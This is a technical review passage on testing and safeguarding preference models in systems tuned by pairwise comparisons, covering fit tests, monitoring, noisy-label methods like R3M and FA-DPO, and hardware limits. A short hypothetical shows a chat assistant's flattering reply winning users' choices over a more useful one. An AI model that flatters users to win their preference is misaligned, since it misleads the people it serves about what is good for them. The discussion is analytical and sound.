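Ten options contain 120 chains of three. Testing each chain at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms on average even if the model were right, so a designer with many options needs a single test that covers all the chains.

The classic test, by Kendall and Smith, counts cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It would not detect a problem with the heating schedules, because A beats both rivals and B beats C. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, add up the squared differences between the observed preferences and those implied by the best-fitting scores. They simulated 30 options, four of which had cyclical preferences, with ten comparisons for each pair. Counting cycles detected the problem 7.8% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate, while their test detected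 it 81.8% of the time. The simulation used 4,350 comparisons, each recording the size of the preference as well as its direction. They also discuss an extension to choices that record only the direction.

Singh and Davidov prove that their tests have no power if the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that no chain of duels leads back to its starting point. This matters for tuning systems because a search that always compares its current favourite with an untried setting produces this pattern. After 60 duels, it has linked 61 settings without closing a loop, so some set of scores will fit the answers however the person chooses. The designer therefore has to reserve some duels for closing loops.

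Concentrating those duels on fewer pairs also helps. In a simulation with very uneven data, where the cyclical preferences were among the pairs with the most comparisons, restricting the test to well-sampled pairs raised its power from 10.7% to about 68%.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) gives a test that uses choices directly and works with either link function. The test fits the scores to half of the data, then uses the other half to estimate how far the real choice probabilities are from the fitted ones. The paper sets the threshold by simulating many datasets in which the model is true and taking the value that this estimate exceeds in only 5% of them.

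When every pair appears equally often, the smallest typical error that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of options and k is the number of duels per pair. Halving that error takes four times as many duels per pair. The guarantee requires at least four duels per pair, which is the number Houben and colleagues collected in an hour and a half. The formula omits a constant, so a designer still has to run simulations to find how many duels a study needs.

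The test was applied to votes from a public chatbot leaderboard, with the data split at random many times. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold with small groups of chatbots, and about 60% did with 21 chatbots. This is good evidence that one score per chatbot does not fully describe the votes, but not that larger groups fit worse, because adding chatbots also makes the test more sensitive. The analysis also tracked which reply came first, so a habit of favouring the first reply would count as a misfit even if the scores were right.

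Makur and Singh (2024) point out in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that no test covers pairs that nobody compared. Testing is harder for interfaces that offer longer lists. The counterpart of the Bradley-Terry model for lists assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that the number of answers a general test of this assumption needs to be reliable in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of options.

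A failed test does not show which choices violate the model. With equal numbers of duels, the fit to the heating schedules is wrong by 15 percentage points on every pair, so the errors do not single out any pair. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns against measuring cycles as a distance from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, because the cycles have already distorted that fit. It instead splits each log-odds into a difference in strength and a cyclical remainder, and estimates the two together. For the schedules, an even split gives a remainder of 0.80 for each pair and puts B 0.40 above A, compared with 0.22 in the ordinary fit.

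### Predicting answers the model has not seen

Holding back some duels and predicting them afterwards can reveal many more kinds of error. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability that the first option wins and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. For a pair with a real choice probability of p, the expected score is

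p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is noise, which no model can remove. Two answers to the same duel disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the best possible Brier score is half the disagreement rate in the repeated duels. Unlike the accuracy ceiling, this score depends only on the disagreement rate, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs.

This check is good at finding a missing outcome, such as the knee pain that the exoskeleton's system didn't record. If the person picks the painless setting every time, the best possible score is 0, but the system predicts a 50% chance of that choice and scores 0.25. The log-odds test might miss the problem, because giving each setting its own value would fit the person's choices perfectly.

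The check needs a lot of data to detect subtler errors. The best possible score for the heating schedules is 0.193, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores 0.215. With 60 held-out duels and 60 repeated ones, the standard error of the difference is about 0.036, which is larger than the difference. About 1,000 of each would be enough to detect the difference. The log-odds test needs far fewer duels because it tests for only one kind of error.

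The choice of which duels to hold back also matters. The search that kept comparing schedule A with its rivals gave B a 45% chance against C instead of 90%, so its model would score 0.29 on B-C duels, worse than a coin toss. Held-out duels taken at random from the search would hardly ever include that pair. Designers should draw held-out duels from the choices that will matter in use. Also holding back the last part of a session can reveal that the person's preferences have changed.

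### Monitoring a running session

Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021), who work for a hearing-aid maker, wanted to track during a session how well a system had learned a wearer's preferences, without knowing the true ones. Their paper, *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, proposes a measure called remaining system uncertainty, which is based on the KL divergence between the user's real answer probabilities and the system's predictions.

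Since the system doesn't know the real probabilities, it has to calculate the measure from the users that its model allows. Ignatenko and colleagues assume that utility has a single peak and that answers follow the probit formula. A wearer with one favourite setting for restaurants and another for music does not fit these assumptions, but the measure could still fall as the system settled on the best-fitting wrong model. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop than for detecting misspecification. Ignatenko and colleagues tested it only in simulations.

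A better test compares the system's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose it predicts 50 answers, each with 80% confidence. It should get about 40 right, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If it gets only 32 right, the model is probably wrong or the person has changed. Duels predicted at 50% contribute nothing to this test, because neither answer would be surprising. Many acquisition rules tend to select such duels, so the system needs to occasionally ask a question whose answer it predicts with high confidence.

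Checking after every duel also makes false alarms more likely. If the designer repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate 50 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than 5%. Makur and Singh prove error limits that hold across all rounds at once, though a designer would have to estimate the constants by simulation.

When people can answer "I don't know", as in the interfaces that Ou and colleagues tested, a rising share of such answers suggests that the questions have become too hard or that the person has no settled preference. A choice model that discards these answers cannot detect either problem.

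### A blind comparison at the end

The final check tests whether tuning worked without relying on the user model. The person compares the tuned setting with a good default, without knowing which is which. The retinal-implant and exoskeleton studies both ended with similar comparisons, although they compared the tuned settings with weak alternatives.

With 39 duels against one default, the tuned setting must win at least 27 to be significantly better at the 5% level. If the person really prefers it 75% of the time, it has about an 85% chance of passing. That chance falls to about 15% if they prefer it only 60% of the time, so a failed comparison is weak evidence that tuning was useless.

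Blinding people to the labels takes almost no effort, and it guards against the possibility that they favour a setting because they worked for it. The evidence for such an effect in hearing aids is thin. *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects* compared an elaborate fitting process with a simple one and found no significant difference on two questionnaires about everyday hearing. Of its 30 participants, 22 had a preference, mostly because of sound quality, but 12 preferred the first fitting and 10 the second.

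A badly wrong user model can still find a good setting, as the students' duels in the retinal implant study suggested, so winning this comparison does not show that the model is right.

### Auditing a simulated user

Before relying on a simulated user, developers can compare its behaviour with that of real people on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues propose their User-Sim Index for this kind of pre-deployment audit. It needs conversations with several groups of people, whose agreement with one another sets the ceiling for the simulator's score. With three human conversations per task, that ceiling is reliable overall but not for any single task.

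An audit should also check how much a simulated user's answers vary. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used a language model to simulate 200 people from interviews with them. When tested again two weeks later, the people repeated 80% of their answers to general survey questions and 53% of their choices in economic games. Two runs of the simulations agreed on 96% of the questions and 89% of the games. Some people may have changed their minds during the two weeks, so noise may not explain the whole difference. But an optimiser developed with such consistent simulated users may assume far more reliable answers than real people give.

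Testing a trained assistant with simulators it was not trained on checks whether it has merely adapted to the quirks of one simulated user. This requires no new human data, but it misses errors that all the simulators share. In Suh and colleagues' study, one assistant improved with every simulator but hardly at all with people.

### Few live systems have used these checks

Little published work applies these checks to a system while it tunes itself to a person. None of the tuning trials with people described earlier reports a goodness-of-fit test or a log-odds test for individual users. The closest among them is Liao and colleagues' novelty detector for typists, which monitored performance instead of preferences.

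*Bayesian optimization for automatic design of face stimuli* (2020) reports a retest in which six people went through the same adaptive search twice. The two resulting maps of their responses had an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the first map and one based on randomly chosen faces was only 0.41. Random sampling may have produced a poorer map, but the difference could also arise if the map depended on which faces people were shown. In a related comparison, maps from the same person had a correlation of 0.76 and maps from different people 0.64, so much of the consistency came from shared tastes.

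A non-adaptive hearing-aid study by Houben and colleagues shows one way to check the model for individual users. They plotted how often each listener chose each strength, alongside the fitted curve, which assumed that preference rises to a single peak and then falls. The curve followed the trend for nearly every listener.

They also sorted the listeners into three groups by whether they preferred no, medium or strong noise reduction, and suggest that about 15 duels could place a new patient. For five listeners, however, random subsets of up to 40 duels gave the right group less than half the time. Even this accuracy is a little optimistic, because the "right" group came from an analysis that included those same answers.

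### Several user models can pass every check

Suppose a chat assistant offers three replies, A, B and C, to a business plan. Their real values to the user are 1, 0.5 and 0, but B is flattering, which adds 1 to its appeal, so the user chooses as if the values were 1, 1.5 and 0. The user picks B over A 62% of the time, B over C 82% and A over C 73%.

These choices satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Repeated duels would show ordinary noise, the log-odds would be additive, and the fitted model would predict new answers as well as any model could. In a blind comparison, B would beat A. All of these results would be the same if the user did value B at 1.5, perhaps because they wanted encouragement.

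If a user's choices meet the condition that Pukdee and colleagues derived, some set of scores reproduces those choices, but the scores may not measure what is good for the person. The two accounts of this user predict the same behaviour, as do the two explanations of why someone skips the gym, so more duels cannot show which account is right. The designer needs other evidence, such as whether the business plan worked.

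## Safeguards and what each protects against

A designer who suspects that the user model is wrong can either correct the faulty part or limit the damage it does. Most published methods address only one fault, and some rely on an assumption that another fault would violate.

### Random mistakes

Random mistakes may need no special treatment. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed language models trained on comparisons in which a random share ε of the answers is the wrong way round. They measured how often the trained model misjudges new comparisons. If the data fall into two well-separated clusters, one for each correct answer, this error stays close to zero as long as ε is below

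1/2 − K · √(ln N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and K gets smaller as the clusters get tighter. Even if 40% of the answers are wrong, the correct answer still has a 60% majority, which enough data will reveal. The number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Going from 10% wrong answers to 40% therefore multiplies it by 16, and going from 40% to 45% multiplies it by another 4.

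Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject a certain attitude, with up to half of the labels reversed. Accuracy stayed high with more labels reversed when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart. They suggest measuring this distance before training and, if it is small, using a method that is more robust to reversed labels.

The guarantee covers only which reply the model ranks higher. As the scripted teachers showed, random reversals still make strong preferences look weak.

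Im and Li also expect the result to hold when some comparisons are more error-prone than others, with the average error rate in place of ε. Using the average is safe only if the errors are unrelated to the content. Suppose people misjudge every comparison in which one reply is much longer, and these make up 20% of the data. The average error rate is only 20%, but a flexible model will learn the wrong answer for all of these comparisons.

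### Treating surprising answers as outliers

R3M, a method from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assumes that a few answers are wrong and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer its own correction δ:

P(recorded answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + δ)))

Here d is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. A large δ can explain an answer that the rewards cannot. To keep most corrections at zero, training adds a penalty of λ·|δ|, and the best correction for given rewards is then

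δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − d, 0)

In ordinary training, an answer to which the model assigned probability q influences the rewards with a weight of 1 − q. R3M in effect caps this weight at λ. With λ = 0.3, an answer assigned a probability of 5% has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.95, while one assigned 80% keeps its weight of 0.2. R3M adds negligible computation, but the designer has to choose λ.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the reward differences is at most a constant times (s + m)/n, where s is the number of wrong answers, m the number of rewards to learn and n the total number of answers. The bound shrinks to zero only if the share of wrong answers does too. If 10% of answers are wrong however large n gets, the bound never falls below 0.1 times the constant.

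The theorem is a weaker argument for R3M than it seems. It uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1, at which a correction never reduces the loss by more than the penalty it adds. Every correction is therefore zero, and R3M is identical to ordinary training. The theorem shows that ordinary training tolerates rare mistakes, so the case for using R3M instead rests on its experiments.

In those experiments, scripted teachers with various faults trained three simulated robots. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. With the noisiest random teacher, R3M raised the score of a four-legged robot from 0.53 to 0.66. Another teacher reversed the clearest comparisons, which made up about a quarter of those in which the first clip was better. With that teacher, R3M raised a different robot's score only from 0.09 to 0.21. Scores varied a lot between runs, but R3M had the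 higher average in all but one setting.

Bukharin and colleagues also added R3M to direct preference optimisation and trained Llama-2 7B on comparisons made by people. Another language model judged the results on 800 dialogue prompts and 800 summarisation prompts. The version with R3M beat the starting model in 64.1% of dialogues and 62.1% of summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for the version without it.

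R3M applied a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. These figures depend on λ, so they do not measure how many mistakes people made. Im and Li cite estimates that over a quarter of the labels in the same dialogue dataset are noisy.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

People probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, for example when both replies are long. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), therefore estimates a separate flip probability ε for each comparison. It uses the same formula as for the scripted teachers' random reversals, (1 − 2ε) · p + ε, where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded answer.

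A small logistic model predicts ε, the probability that a preference label is flipped, from the replies' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the gap between their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this flip model and the language model.

If ε is 0.1 and p is 0.05, the answer's weight in the language model's update is 0.27 instead of the usual 0.95. At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero, and above 0.5 it is negative, so the system learns the opposite of what the person answered.

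Xu and colleagues prove that training on the flipped data leads to the same model as training on clean data if the flip probabilities are right. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the language model already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Each proof assumes that the other model is already correct, so together they do not guarantee that training both models from scratch will work.

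With 40% of the labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B identified the better reply in 78.9% of clean test comparisons after FA-DPO and in 65.0% after ordinary direct preference optimisation. The two methods took about the same amount of computation. However, Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model of the same features and reversed every answer whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. They made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the lengths, but the simulated annotator still came from the same family as the flip model, and real annotators are unlikely to be so predictable.

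### Why a consistent bias gets through

Suppose a person with a retinal implant compares a sharp, dim image with a blurred, bright one 100 times and picks the bright one 95 times. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training puts the bright image's chance of winning at 95%. The five choices of the sharp image look like outliers, and R3M with λ = 0.3 limits the pull of each. The forces now balance when

95 · (1 − q) = 5 · 0.3

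which gives q = 98.4%. If the bright image really is more useful and the five other answers were slips, this is an improvement. But if the person needs the sharp image to read and simply has a habit of picking whatever is brighter, the five answers were the only good ones, and R3M has weakened them. As with the flattering reply to the business plan, the answers alone cannot show which is true.

If the person always picks the brighter image, scores that rise with brightness fit every answer, so R3M has no outliers to correct.

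FA-DPO similarly cannot learn that people favour longer replies, because its features stay the same when the two replies swap places. It can still learn that people are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly.

One of R3M's tests used a teacher that consistently gave more weight to the end of each clip. R3M mostly still helped, and in the most extreme version it raised one robot's score from 0.69 to 0.79. This is probably because the reward model scores each moment without information about its position in the clip. It therefore cannot fully reproduce the teacher's bias, so some of the biased answers contradict others and look like outliers. A bias towards brightness is more dangerous because a reward model that takes the image as input can reproduce it perfectly.

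### An unknown link function

R3M and FA-DPO both keep the logistic curve, whereas *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) lets the data determine it. The method still assumes that people choose according to the difference between two hidden rewards, but any curve that never falls may turn that difference into a probability. The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward within a set distance of the original language model, measured, for example, by KL divergence.

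Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 90%. The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit this, because it predicts only 69% for A over C. A free curve can fit it by assigning 60% to one reward gap and 90% to a gap twice as large. Reward gaps add up along a chain, which lets the system learn the rewards and the curve together. The overall scale of the rewards is still unknown, but the limit on distance from the original model makes it irrelevant.

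A free curve doesn't help with the heating schedules. The gap between A and C would have to be the largest of the three, but A beats C least often, and no rising curve can give the largest gap the lowest probability. The method also assumes the same curve for every comparison, which is wrong for a reader who is attentive to short replies and careless with long ones.

Kallus uses the implicit rewards from direct preference optimisation and offers three ways to fit them:

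- **Staircase.** For each candidate policy, sort the comparisons by reward gap, fit the best rising staircase to the answers, and keep the policy with the best fit. Kallus proves that this converges to the optimal policy, but not how fast.
- **Smooth curve.** Estimate the curve by averaging the answers to comparisons with similar reward gaps. This comes with a convergence rate, and small errors in the curve barely affect the policy.
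- **Ranking.** Choose the policy whose reward gaps best separate the comparisons that the first option won from those that the second won. This needs no curve, but its guaranteed rate can be much slower. The practical version also replaces the exact objective with a logistic approximation, which the theorem does not cover.

Kallus tested these methods on simulated answers that followed increasingly distorted curves. On the most distorted curve, an option with an advantage of 1 won 56% of the time and one with an advantage of 2 won 94%. All the methods did well with the ordinary logistic curve. As the distortion grew, direct preference optimisation got worse, and so did the ranking method, probably because of its logistic approximation. The smooth-curve method remained the best throughout.

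A small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model gave similar results, except that the ranking method was the most stable of the three. A reward model supplied the hidden rewards in that test, so neither experiment shows how the methods handle people's answers.

The proofs assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy. If it does not, Kallus expects each method to approach its own best approximation. The three approximations may differ, and none is necessarily the policy in the class closest to the optimal one, because each method selects the policy that best fits the answers. Kallus leaves the theory of this case to future work.

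In the earlier example with three replies and one parameter, nearly all the duels were between replies 1 and 3, and fitting them made the best reply, reply 2, less likely. A free curve would not prevent this, because reply 1 wins most of those duels, so any rising curve pushes the parameter the same way. AuxDPO was designed to address this fault, but it keeps the logistic curve.

### Near-ties

Kallus's distorted curve is almost flat in the middle, as if people could not perceive small differences. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can perceive the just-noticeable difference. Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, build such a threshold into the probit model and let people answer that they notice no difference. If d is the difference in utility, s the size of the random nudges and γ the threshold, then

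P(first) = Φ((d − γ) / (√2·s))

P(second) = Φ((−d − γ) / (√2·s))

and the rest of the probability goes to "no difference". For the steadier version of Alice, with d = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the ordinary probit model gave the better temperature an 87% chance. With a threshold of 0.5, she picks it 66% of the time, notices no difference 30% of the time and picks the worse one 3% of the time. If the two temperatures are equally good, she notices no difference 52% of the time.

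The system learns from a tie that two utilities are close, whereas the optimisers that Ou and colleagues tested had to discard ties. It learns the threshold γ along with the utility. Its acquisition rule tends to choose pairs whose utilities differ by about γ, avoiding near-ties and pairs with an obvious winner.

In simulations on seven standard test functions, 10–34% of random comparisons would have been ties. After 30 rounds, the learned utility ranked random pairs of settings correctly 4 to 9 percentage points more often than the same method with γ fixed at zero. When the simulated users never reported a tie, an existing method found better settings. The simulated users all answered according to the three-way formula that the system assumed, so the simulations did not test whether real people follow it.

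Erarslan and colleagues also had three operators tune a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes. The operators compared each sample with the previous one while it was still warm. After 30 rounds, all three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found better ones in one to four attempts of their own. Each operator reported only two to four ties, and the trial did not compare the system with one that lacked the threshold. The trial therefore shows that the search works in a factory-like setting, but gives little evidence of what the threshold adds.

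The model can also be wrong about ties. Operators sometimes could not choose between two samples because each was poor in a different way. The system treats a tie as evidence that the two utilities are close, but the operator may not know how to weigh one defect against the other.

### Uncertain utility

After asking only ten questions, a system may still have many plausible utility functions for the user. One response is to work out each option's guaranteed utility, which is its lowest value under any of these functions, and recommend the option for which it is highest.

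In the earlier heating example, one schedule scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.3 for economy, and the other scores 0.55 for both. If the only constraint on the user's weights for comfort and economy is that they add up to 1, the first schedule could be worth as little as 0.3, while the second is always worth 0.55, so the system recommends the second. If the user then says they prefer the first, the weight on comfort must be at least 0.42. The first schedule is now at least as good under every remaining weight, so the system recommends it instead.

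*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested a method of this kind that also chooses its questions cautiously. For each possible question, the method calculates the best utility it could guarantee after the least helpful answer, then asks the question with the highest guarantee.

The method tolerates inconsistent answers up to a total error budget, which is about 0.57 units of utility for ten answers with this study's settings. The guarantee holds as long as the total error stays within that budget, even if all the errors point the same way. But the budget assumes independent errors, so it grows only with the square root of the number of answers. A consistent bias of 0.1 per answer adds up to 1 over ten answers, well over the budget.

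In the trial, 193 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, compared policies for allocating scarce intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 policies differed in features such as life-years saved and survival rates by age. Everyone answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, with puzzles in between to clear their memory. They then compared the two resulting recommendations.

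Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 (61%) chose the recommendation based on the method's questions and 61 (39%) chose the one based on random questions. Johnston and colleagues describe this as outperforming random questions by 21%, the difference between the two shares. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

This is better evidence than most safeguards have, because each person served as their own control. It supports the choice of questions more than the cautious recommendation, since both halves of the trial used the same worst-case rule to make it. The participants also had no patients to treat, and they spent an average of 6.5 minutes on the whole questionnaire. If they consistently misread a feature, the same mistake would probably have influenced their final choice.

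The method requires heavy computation, so to avoid delays the researchers worked out the next question in advance for almost 30,000 possible sequences of answers. Its guarantee also depends on utility being a weighted sum of the listed features. If the user cares about something else, such as whether a policy is easy to explain to families, the true utility may be lower than the guaranteed one.

### Misleading advice

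Sometimes a person helps optimise something that instruments can measure. In *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023), experts compare pairs of candidate designs for lithium-ion batteries and pick the more promising one. The system tests that design and records the result. It keeps one estimate based on the measurements and another based on the expert's choices, and combines them to select the next pair.

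The expert's influence fades over time. In round t, the weight on the expert's estimate is at most

1 / (1 + γt²)

where γ is a setting that controls how fast the influence fades. With γ = 0.01, the weight can be up to 50% in round 10, 10% in round 30 and 1% in round 100.

Adachi and colleagues call the result a no-harm guarantee. Even if the expert gives deliberately bad advice, the search will eventually behave like ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses only the measurements. They also report that experts working with the system found good battery designs faster than eight other methods did.

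The guarantee compares the search with one that ignores the expert, not with a good existing battery, and it doesn't limit how many early experiments bad advice could waste. A laboratory that can run only 20 experiments would still give the expert up to 20% of the weight at the end. The guarantee also doesn't make any individual experiment safe.

An optimiser that stops using a person's answers needs another source of data. Liao and colleagues' keyboard optimiser had one, because it measured typing speed and accuracy. A thermostat that learns only from Alice's answers has no data left if it ignores them. The closest equivalent safeguard is to keep a good default setting unless Alice prefers the tuned one in a blind comparison. This protects her from ending up with a setting she likes less than the default, but not from discomfort during the search.

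### Dangerous proposals

Even one bad proposal can do damage during a search. Many acquisition rules are optimistic. For example, the upper confidence bound, which Adachi and colleagues build on, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimated value. A risk-averse rule subtracts that multiple instead.

Suppose one exoskeleton setting has an estimated utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has an estimate of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Adding two standard deviations gives 1.4 and 2.8, so an optimistic rule selects the second setting. Subtracting them gives 0.6 and −0.4, so a risk-averse rule selects the first. The risk-averse rule explores more slowly and may never reach a better setting that lies beyond an uncertain region.

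A risk-averse rule is only as reliable as the user model, because its standard deviations come from that model. If the kernel assumes that utility changes gradually, the system will be confident about a setting just past the point where the motor starts to strain the wearer's knee. A rule based on duels also protects only against settings that the wearer would dislike, and a comfortable setting may still be unsafe.

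Menn and colleagues collected crash reports in their robot trials. A system can treat such a report as direct evidence that the setting is worse than any that did not crash, and the kernel applies that evidence to similar settings. However, the system can learn this way only after some crashes have happened, which is acceptable for a quadcopter but not for an implant that could injure the eye.

To prevent irreversible harm, designers need limits that the optimiser cannot change, such as the stimulation limits built into most retinal implants. These limits don't depend on the user model, so they still work when it is completely wrong. However, designers have to choose the right quantity to limit. A maximum current for each electrode, for instance, does not by itself limit the total current from 225 electrodes. A limit strict enough to protect everyone may also rule out the best setting for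 some people.

### Matching safeguards to faults

Some safeguards can work against each other. If someone's preferences change, their first few new answers will contradict the old ones. Recency weighting, which Park and Collins used for exoskeleton users, gives these answers extra weight, while R3M may treat them as outliers. A designer who adds both should test them together on a simulated user whose preferences change.

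The table also includes safeguards described in earlier sections. The largest gap is in its last row.

| Fault | Safeguard | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | More answers, or R3M | Proof for random flips and for rare mistakes; simulation; human-labelled text judged by AI | Can suppress correct answers when most are biased |
| Mistakes that depend on the content | FA-DPO | Proof if the flip model is right; simulated flips | Cannot learn which way a bias points |
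| Unknown link function | Semiparametric preference optimisation | Proof if the policy class contains the optimum; simulation | No test on human answers |
| Policy class too limited | AuxDPO | Proof for small changes to the model; tests on preference datasets | Keeps the logistic curve |
| Near-ties | Just-noticeable-difference model | Simulation; three operators without a control | Confuses "equally good" with "cannot compare" |
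| Uncertain utility | Worst-case elicitation | Guarantee within the assumed utilities; simulation; 193 people | Fails if an important feature is missing |
| Several sets of priorities | Archetype mixture | Simulation | No test with people |
| Gradual change in the user | Recency weighting | Simulation | Sudden changes |
| Misleading advice about a measurable goal | Fading human influence | Proof for the long run; battery-design experiments with experts | Early rounds; goals that only the person can judge |
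| Unrealistic simulated users | Fine-tuning the simulator on human messages | Simulation; 283 people | People tested it only on writing tasks |
| Dangerous proposals | Risk-averse rules, crash reports and hardware limits | Robot trials for crash reports; hardware limits work without a user model | Risk-averse rules trust the model's own uncertainty |
| Consistent bias that the model can reproduce | Evidence from outside the duels, such as a reading test | None of the methods above detects it from answers alone | Outcomes may be slow or costly to measure |
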